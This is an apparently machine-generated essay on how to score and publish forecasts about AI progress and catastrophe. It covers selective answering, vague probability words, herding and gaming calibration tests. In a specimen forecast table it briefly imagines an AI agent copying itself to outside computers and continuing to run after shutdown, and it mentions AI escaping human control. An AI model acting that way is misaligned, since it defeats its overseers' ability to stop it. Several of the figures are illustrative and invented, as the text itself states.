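A little-known bet fits Yudkowsky's position better. A commenter under Caplan's 2017 announcement reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if anyone ever creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. This bet has no deadline and tests whether such AI is deadly. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. If he could earn 2% above inflation for thirty years, the limit would be about 1.8%. The stake was tiny and the account comes from one anonymous person, but the bet shows that someone who refuses to name years can still commit to a claim about what would happen once such AI exists.

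Bets are a poor measure of belief when one side can't collect after a win. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, both sides could spend their winnings, but MacAskill's side would win in a world where people are suddenly much richer and an extra dollar probably means less to them. Its members may therefore need a somewhat higher chance of winning than the 20% at which they would break even in dollars to find the bet attractive.

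When forecasters state probabilities, readers don't have to infer what they believe. In November 2026 the podcaster Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1.

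### How skipping questions improves a score

Suppose two equally skilled forecasters face ten questions about whether various events will happen. Both know that the probability is 95% for five of the events and 50% for the other five. They expect a Brier score of 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95²) on each 95% question and 0.25 on each 50% question.

One forecaster answers only the near-certain questions and expects an average Brier score of 0.048. The other knows exactly as much but answers all ten questions and expects 0.149, which is about three times worse. Graders can correct for this difference in several ways.

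| Method | Answers five questions | Answers all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| Shared questions only | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Missing answers filled in as 50% | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Difference from an equally skilled crowd | 0 | 0 |

The simplest remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered, but this discards their other answers and may leave too few questions to compare. Imputing (filling in) the missing answers keeps every question, but the choice of number matters. If nearly everyone gave an event a 2% chance and it didn't happen, filling in 50% gives the forecaster who didn't answer a penalty of 0.25 on a question that almost anyone could have answered well. Filling in the crowd's median is fairer because it assumes the forecaster knew what an ordinary participant knew.

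Scoring forecasters relative to other people, as Metaculus's Peer score does, removes most of the advantage of choosing easy questions, since everyone else does well on those too. But a forecaster can still raise their average by answering only the questions where the crowd looks most mistaken. Suppose someone would beat the crowd by 0.10 on two questions and by 0.02 on eight others. Answering only the two gives them an average advantage of 0.10, while answering all ten gives 0.036. Adding up the advantages instead of averaging them fixes this, because the total is 0.20 for the two questions and 0.36 for all ten.

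Commentators on AI usually choose their own questions, often late. Someone might privately expect ten trends to continue and write only about the six that did, so readers see six successes and no failures. A grader can't fill in the missing four without knowing what they were, but could test commentators from now on. Each January, the grader would draw twenty AI questions at random from a public forecasting site, send them to prominent people on all sides, and publish every answer and refusal. The grader would score each refusal as the crowd's median forecast, so that participants couldn't gain by answering only the safe questions.

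### Whether silence is bad news

Economists have an argument that readers should treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed it in 1981, for sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers. Imagine five sellers whose goods are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. If all five say nothing, buyers will pay the average, $60. The sellers of the $100 and $80 goods can get more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then know that the remaining goods are worth $40 on average, so the seller of the $60 good speaks too. That lowers the average to $30, and the seller of the $40 good speaks as well. Only the worst seller gains nothing by speaking, so buyers can infer that anyone still silent has the worst product.

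Applied to forecasting, this argument implies that people who publish no forecasts are the worst forecasters only under assumptions that often fail.

Silence identifies the worst product only if disclosure is free. If proving quality costs each seller $25, the $100 and $80 sellers still disclose, but the $60 seller would keep only $35 after paying. That seller does better by staying silent and receiving $40, the average value of the three silent sellers' goods. Silence then suggests a below-average product, though not necessarily the worst. Employers, hostile journalists and the time that careful forecasting takes similarly discourage forecasters from giving dates or probabilities.

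Sellers also have to know their own quality and be able to prove it. People who have never scored their forecasts don't know how good they are, so readers can't infer it from their silence. Publishing a p(doom) of 20% doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, and its accuracy may stay unknown for the rest of the century. Near-term forecasts fit the economists' argument better, because anyone can check them within a year or two.

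Finally, the audience has to agree on what counts as good news and think less of people who stay silent. Many followers of well-known commentators don't mind the lack of numbers. A median forecast of 2028 might also impress people who fear AI but embarrass the forecaster in front of people who don't, so someone with a mixed audience may stay silent whatever their number is.

Silence is usually weak evidence of poor judgment. If 40% of good forecasters and 20% of poor ones publish their probabilities, silence is 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, times as likely from a poor forecaster. A reader who began at 50% should then move only to 57% that a silent forecaster is poor. The evidence is stronger when someone says they can see that a public forecast is wrong but still won't enter their own. That person claims to know how good their judgment is, and they risk little by entering a forecast except being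 wrong. Yudkowsky took this position towards Metaculus in 2022. The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who calls everyone else's dates absurd, or a company leader who promises imminent superintelligence, if they refuse to put a probability on next year's results.

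## What explicit numbers and published updates add, and what they cost

Forecasters who won't give a probability usually use a phrase instead and assume that readers will roughly understand it, but people can interpret the same phrase very differently. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the office had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

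### How people read words such as "likely"

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that defined "almost certain" as 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" as 75%, give or take about 12. Some people in the agency liked the table and others laughed at it. A group Kent called the "poets" thought writers could convey only a general impression of such uncertain matters, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

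Ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017).

Readers often misread probability words even when a report defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, but members of the public put the phrase at 41% on average, as Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports. In a survey of 10,000 people in 24 countries, only 27% read the panel's terms as intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The share rose to 40% when the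 researchers supplied the numbers as well.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, describes a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, and much disagreement about other expressions of likelihood. Aschenbrenner's phrase for AGI by 2027, "strikingly plausible", resembles Kent's "serious possibility" and could cover the same range. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI, and a rival had given it 5%. The outcome favours the rival by only 1.2 to 1 if Aschenbrenner meant 20%, but by almost 5 to 1 if he meant 80%.

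### What rounding does to accuracy

The poets could still argue that the numbers behind the words are guesses, so using vague words loses nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and recalculated the Brier scores. They used two categories to represent phrases such as "we judge that", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain".

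The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because they often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, and were usually right to do so. When forecasts are rounded to the midpoint of one of two equal categories, 2% becomes 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625.

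People seem able to learn useful precision. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training, or to a team, could make finer distinctions than the others. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy.

The study supports putting a number on next year's events more strongly than putting one on human extinction, because people made its forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Rounding ordinary forecasters' lowest and highest probabilities into the outermost of the seven categories improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, so an ordinary person's distinction between 1% and 5% may be mostly noise. The same rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts much worse.

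Without numbers, people could hardly state the disagreement about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.4%. If forecasts are rounded to seven categories, both estimates become 7%.

### Accountability for results and for reasoning

A forecaster who publishes a number is accountable for it, and experiments have produced mixed results on whether accountability improves judgment. In 1996 the psychologists Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people judged better when they expected to justify how they reached their answers. Those who expected to be held accountable only for accuracy did no better than people who were not accountable at all, and in some respects did worse.

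In 2017 Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported different results from a much longer experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. They randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, probably because the accuracy group could learn from the results. The reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Forecasters held accountable for both got some of each benefit, which is a good argument for publishing reasons along with numbers.

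The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people don't know what their audience believes and haven't yet committed to a view. People who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them. Many people who write about AI risk know what their readers believe, so they may benefit less from accountability than the tournament participants did.

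### What a usable forecast contains

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions made since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Anyone can download the original wording and the reasons for the grades. But the predictions didn't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a hit rate of 48% is good. It would show excellent calibration if Benaich and his colleagues had given each prediction about a 50% chance, and severe overconfidence if they had given each one 90%.

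The published reasons are useful because readers can dispute them. The report counts as correct its 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten or Spotify's hits of 2024. As evidence, it cites one song that had come out before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. A note on another prediction counted as correct discloses that the 2024 edition changed it from a company acquiring a chip maker to a company that "acquires or builds" one. Without the note, readers would have no way to know that the prediction had become easier to fulfill.

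Definitions are the other weak point. One entry in the list of open predictions reads only "AGI 2027". Planned Obsolescence is more careful, defining "parity" as the point when the leading AI company would do better to fire its human technical staff than to give up its AI agents. It also discloses that the original forecast was for a slightly different milestone, at which firing all the humans would slow the company by 25% or less. As with the Superhuman AI Researcher, outsiders could only infer that either milestone had been reached, so a public forecast also needs something that people can observe.

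Another open prediction in the State of AI Report comes closer. It is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. The example below restates this as a forecast that someone could grade and adds a claim about catastrophe. Its probabilities are invented.

| Part | AI milestone | Risk claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI agents working alone beat a human-led team at improving an AI model | AI that has escaped human control kills more than 10% of humanity within five years |
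| Who decides | An outside evaluator publishes ten contests, and the AI wins at least eight. The humans may use the same AI. If nobody publishes such a test, the answer is no | United Nations population figures. Three people named in advance judge whether AI was the cause |
| Probability by the end of each year | 2027: 20%; 2028: 35%; 2029: 50%; 2031: 65%; 2035: 80%; later or never: 20% | 2035: 2%; 2050: 5%; 2100: 8%; later or never: 92% |
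| Condition | No law, treaty or joint pledge stops the leading companies from training larger models for six months or more | None |
| What would change the forecast | By July 2027, an outside evaluator finds that AI has sped up progress at a second company by at least 1.5 times. If yes, 65% by 2029; if no, 44% | By the end of 2028, an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its operator shuts down the original. If yes, 14% by 2100; if no, 5.4% |
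| History | 1 October 2026: 40% by 2029. 1 December 2026: 50%, because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. No change to the definition | 1 December 2026: first version |

Requiring eight wins makes a lucky result unlikely, since it would happen only about 5% of the time if the two teams were equally good. But making the test clear also means it only approximates what people care about, because AI could win the contests and still need human researchers for the work the contests leave out.

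A forecaster can also use an unmet condition to excuse a missed prediction, so a conditional forecast should include a probability for the case where the condition fails. For example, a forecaster might give the milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2029 if the companies don't slow down and a 20% chance if they do, with a 15% chance of a slowdown before then. The overall probability is then 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 46%, which a grader can use whether or not the companies slow down.

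The promised changes have to be consistent with the current forecast. If the forecaster sees a 30% chance that an evaluator will report such a speed-up at a second company, the weighted average of the two later probabilities is 0.30 × 65% + 0.70 × 44%, or about 50%. Someone who promised to rise to 65% after such a report and to stay at 50% otherwise would break the martingale rule, and should already be above 50%.

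Lifland and colleagues followed much of this format in November. They linked to their previous forecast, explained the new evidence, and asked readers to report mistakes. Their headline forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 was 35–65%, but that range covered several people, so a grader needs each person's own number to score them individually.

### How a catastrophe forecast becomes partly checkable

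The 8% in the specimen could be the product of three probabilities: an 80% chance that AI matching the best human experts arrives by 2100, a 25% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 40% chance that this kills more than a tenth of humanity. If such AI arrives in 2030, the first probability becomes 100%, and readers can see whether the forecaster keeps the other two or quietly lowers them.

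The question about self-copying agents, also adapted from the State of AI Report's list, gives readers forecasts they can grade by 2028. Suppose the worried forecaster gives it 30% and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it happens, the outcome favours the worried forecaster by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours the sceptic by about 1.4 to 1. The worried forecaster has also promised to move to 14% or 5.4%, depending on the outcome, so readers can check whether they do.

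But the answer would remove only about 2% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average. That uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), starts at 0.074, and the expected reduction equals the average squared change in the forecast, 0.3 × 0.06² + 0.7 × 0.026², or about 0.0015. The answer also wouldn't show whether 14% and 5.4% are sensible responses to it. A set of varied questions would be more informative, though the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier search for such questions barely changed either camp's views.

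### Why some forecasters herd and others exaggerate

Forecasters with a reputation to protect may not report what they believe. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who each combine a shared public estimate with private evidence, and whose audience later judges how good that evidence was.

Suppose the public estimate for AGI is 2040 and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence pointing to 2030. The honest forecast is 2035, and an audience that expects honesty can infer from it that the private evidence pointed to 2030. A forecaster who wants to look well informed would rather appear to have had evidence pointing to 2035, their best guess at the truth. To give that impression, they have to announce a date halfway between 2035 and 2040, or mid-2037, which is closer to the consensus than their honest forecast.

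In the model's equilibrium, the audience correctly anticipates this trick, so it stops working. Forecasts no longer lean towards the consensus, but they convey less information than honest ones would. Ottaviani and Sørensen note the irony that wanting to look like a good forecaster makes someone a worse one. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where the public estimate is so uncertain.

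Contests with one winner have the opposite effect. Suppose a hundred people all think an event has a 60% chance. If they all report 60%, they tie for first place. If one of them reports 70% instead, that person wins outright if the event happens, and so has a 60% chance of winning despite a worse expected Brier score. Forecasters who want to be the one person who saw it coming have a similar incentive to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that professional forecasters' errors fit exaggeration better than herding.

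Organisers can weaken both incentives by rewarding people in proportion to a proper score instead of giving one prize, and by keeping names private until the questions resolve. Other motives would remain. The model leaves out forecasters who care what people do with their forecasts, which in AI include executives selling the technology and campaigners who want to slow it down.

### How to pass a calibration test without knowing anything

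A published record of probabilities can still mislead if people judge it only by calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts. The first is calibration, which measures whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies, and the second measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

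An overconfident forecaster can look well calibrated by adding easy questions. If they gave 90% to ten dramatic claims and only five came true, they can add forty near-certainties at 90%. Once all forty come true, 45 of the 50 claims have come true, which is exactly 90%. Their Brier score is 0.09, worse than the 0.05 of a rival who gave 50% to the dramatic claims and 99% to the easy ones.

A forecaster can even achieve calibration without knowing which questions are easy. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated over a long enough series of forecasts, whatever the weather does. The survey *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) outlines a proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather.

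1. Suppose the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including any random choices it involves. They can calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted forecast, such as a multiple of 1%. In the long run they will be calibrated, apart from a small rounding error.

2. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can randomise, a result called the minimax theorem applies. If a player can keep their expected loss below some level by responding to each strategy the opponent might choose, they also have a single random strategy that does so without knowing the opponent's choice.

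3. The forecaster's loss in this game is their calibration error. They therefore have a random way of choosing forecasts that keeps the error small against every possible sequence of weather.

The randomness is necessary because an opponent who could predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that this problem extends beyond calibration tests. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes someone who reports the true probabilities, then someone who understands the test but knows nothing about the events being forecast can also be nearly sure of passing.

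Hardly anyone who writes about AI is likely to use this method, because it needs a long series of questions answered along the way, and AI forecasters have a few dozen resolved questions at most. Adding easy questions is a much more realistic way to cheat. But the theorem shows that passing a test can't by itself prove that a forecaster knows anything.

Comparing rivals on the same questions solves part of the problem. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The test works much like the likelihood ratios used for the Olympiad bet. Feinberg and Stewart's (2008) cross-calibration test checks each forecaster's calibration separately on the days when a rival gave a particular forecast. In the rain example, it always rains on the days when the expert says 100%, so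 the person who always says 50% fails.

Comparative tests assume that somebody knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that if nobody does, several ignorant forecasters can each pass. Nobody knows the true probabilities for AI, so a comparison can show who has done better but not that the winner is an expert. Including a simple algorithm in the comparison, such as one that extends the current trend, helps because it is harder to beat than it sounds.

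### What publishing costs, and what can reduce the costs

A probability of 8% can convey false precision by making a judgment look like a measurement. This may be a greater risk for people who make forecasts than for those who read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what critics had feared. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters.

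A forecaster can reduce the false precision by also stating how far the number is likely to move. Readers learn much more about the state of the evidence from "8%, and I could easily be at 4% or 15% in a year" than from "8%".

Journalists tend to reduce a forecast's probability distribution to a single year, as they did with *AI 2027*. Forecasters can't prevent this, but they can make it harder by leading with the probability for a fixed date. "A 35% chance by the end of 2028" is short enough for a headline and implies a 65% chance that the event won't happen by then. This format also avoids the appearance of a delay whenever the forecaster's median moves later.

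Critics can easily find misses in the record of someone who publishes dozens of probabilities, but not in that of a vague commentator, so people who publish may decide to stop. The best protection is for critics to state what probability they or their favoured forecaster gave the same event at the time. Someone who gave 30% to an event that didn't happen did only slightly worse than a rival who gave 10%, and no worse than a commentator who gave no number.

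**Private evidence.** AI companies hold much of the best evidence about how fast AI is improving, and forecasters can publish only what they can see and are free to share. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the clearest case, because readers can't check its estimate without the data Anthropic removed. Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with other methods, but these also depend partly on company information. One extends a graph, which Anthropic chose to share, of how much of its research AI does. Another relies on self-reported productivity gains, which they warn may be too optimistic.

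Forecasters who have private evidence can publish two probabilities, one based only on public information and one based on everything they know. Outsiders can then evaluate the reasoning behind the first, and the difference between the two shows how much they are taking on trust. An evaluator such as METR could state how much the withheld data changed its estimate, even if it couldn't describe the data. Anthropic could publish a hash of the removed passages and a date for their release. Readers would still have to take METR's word for now. But if Anthropic released the data in two years, they could check whether METR had interpreted it well, which would help them judge how much to trust METR's next redacted report.
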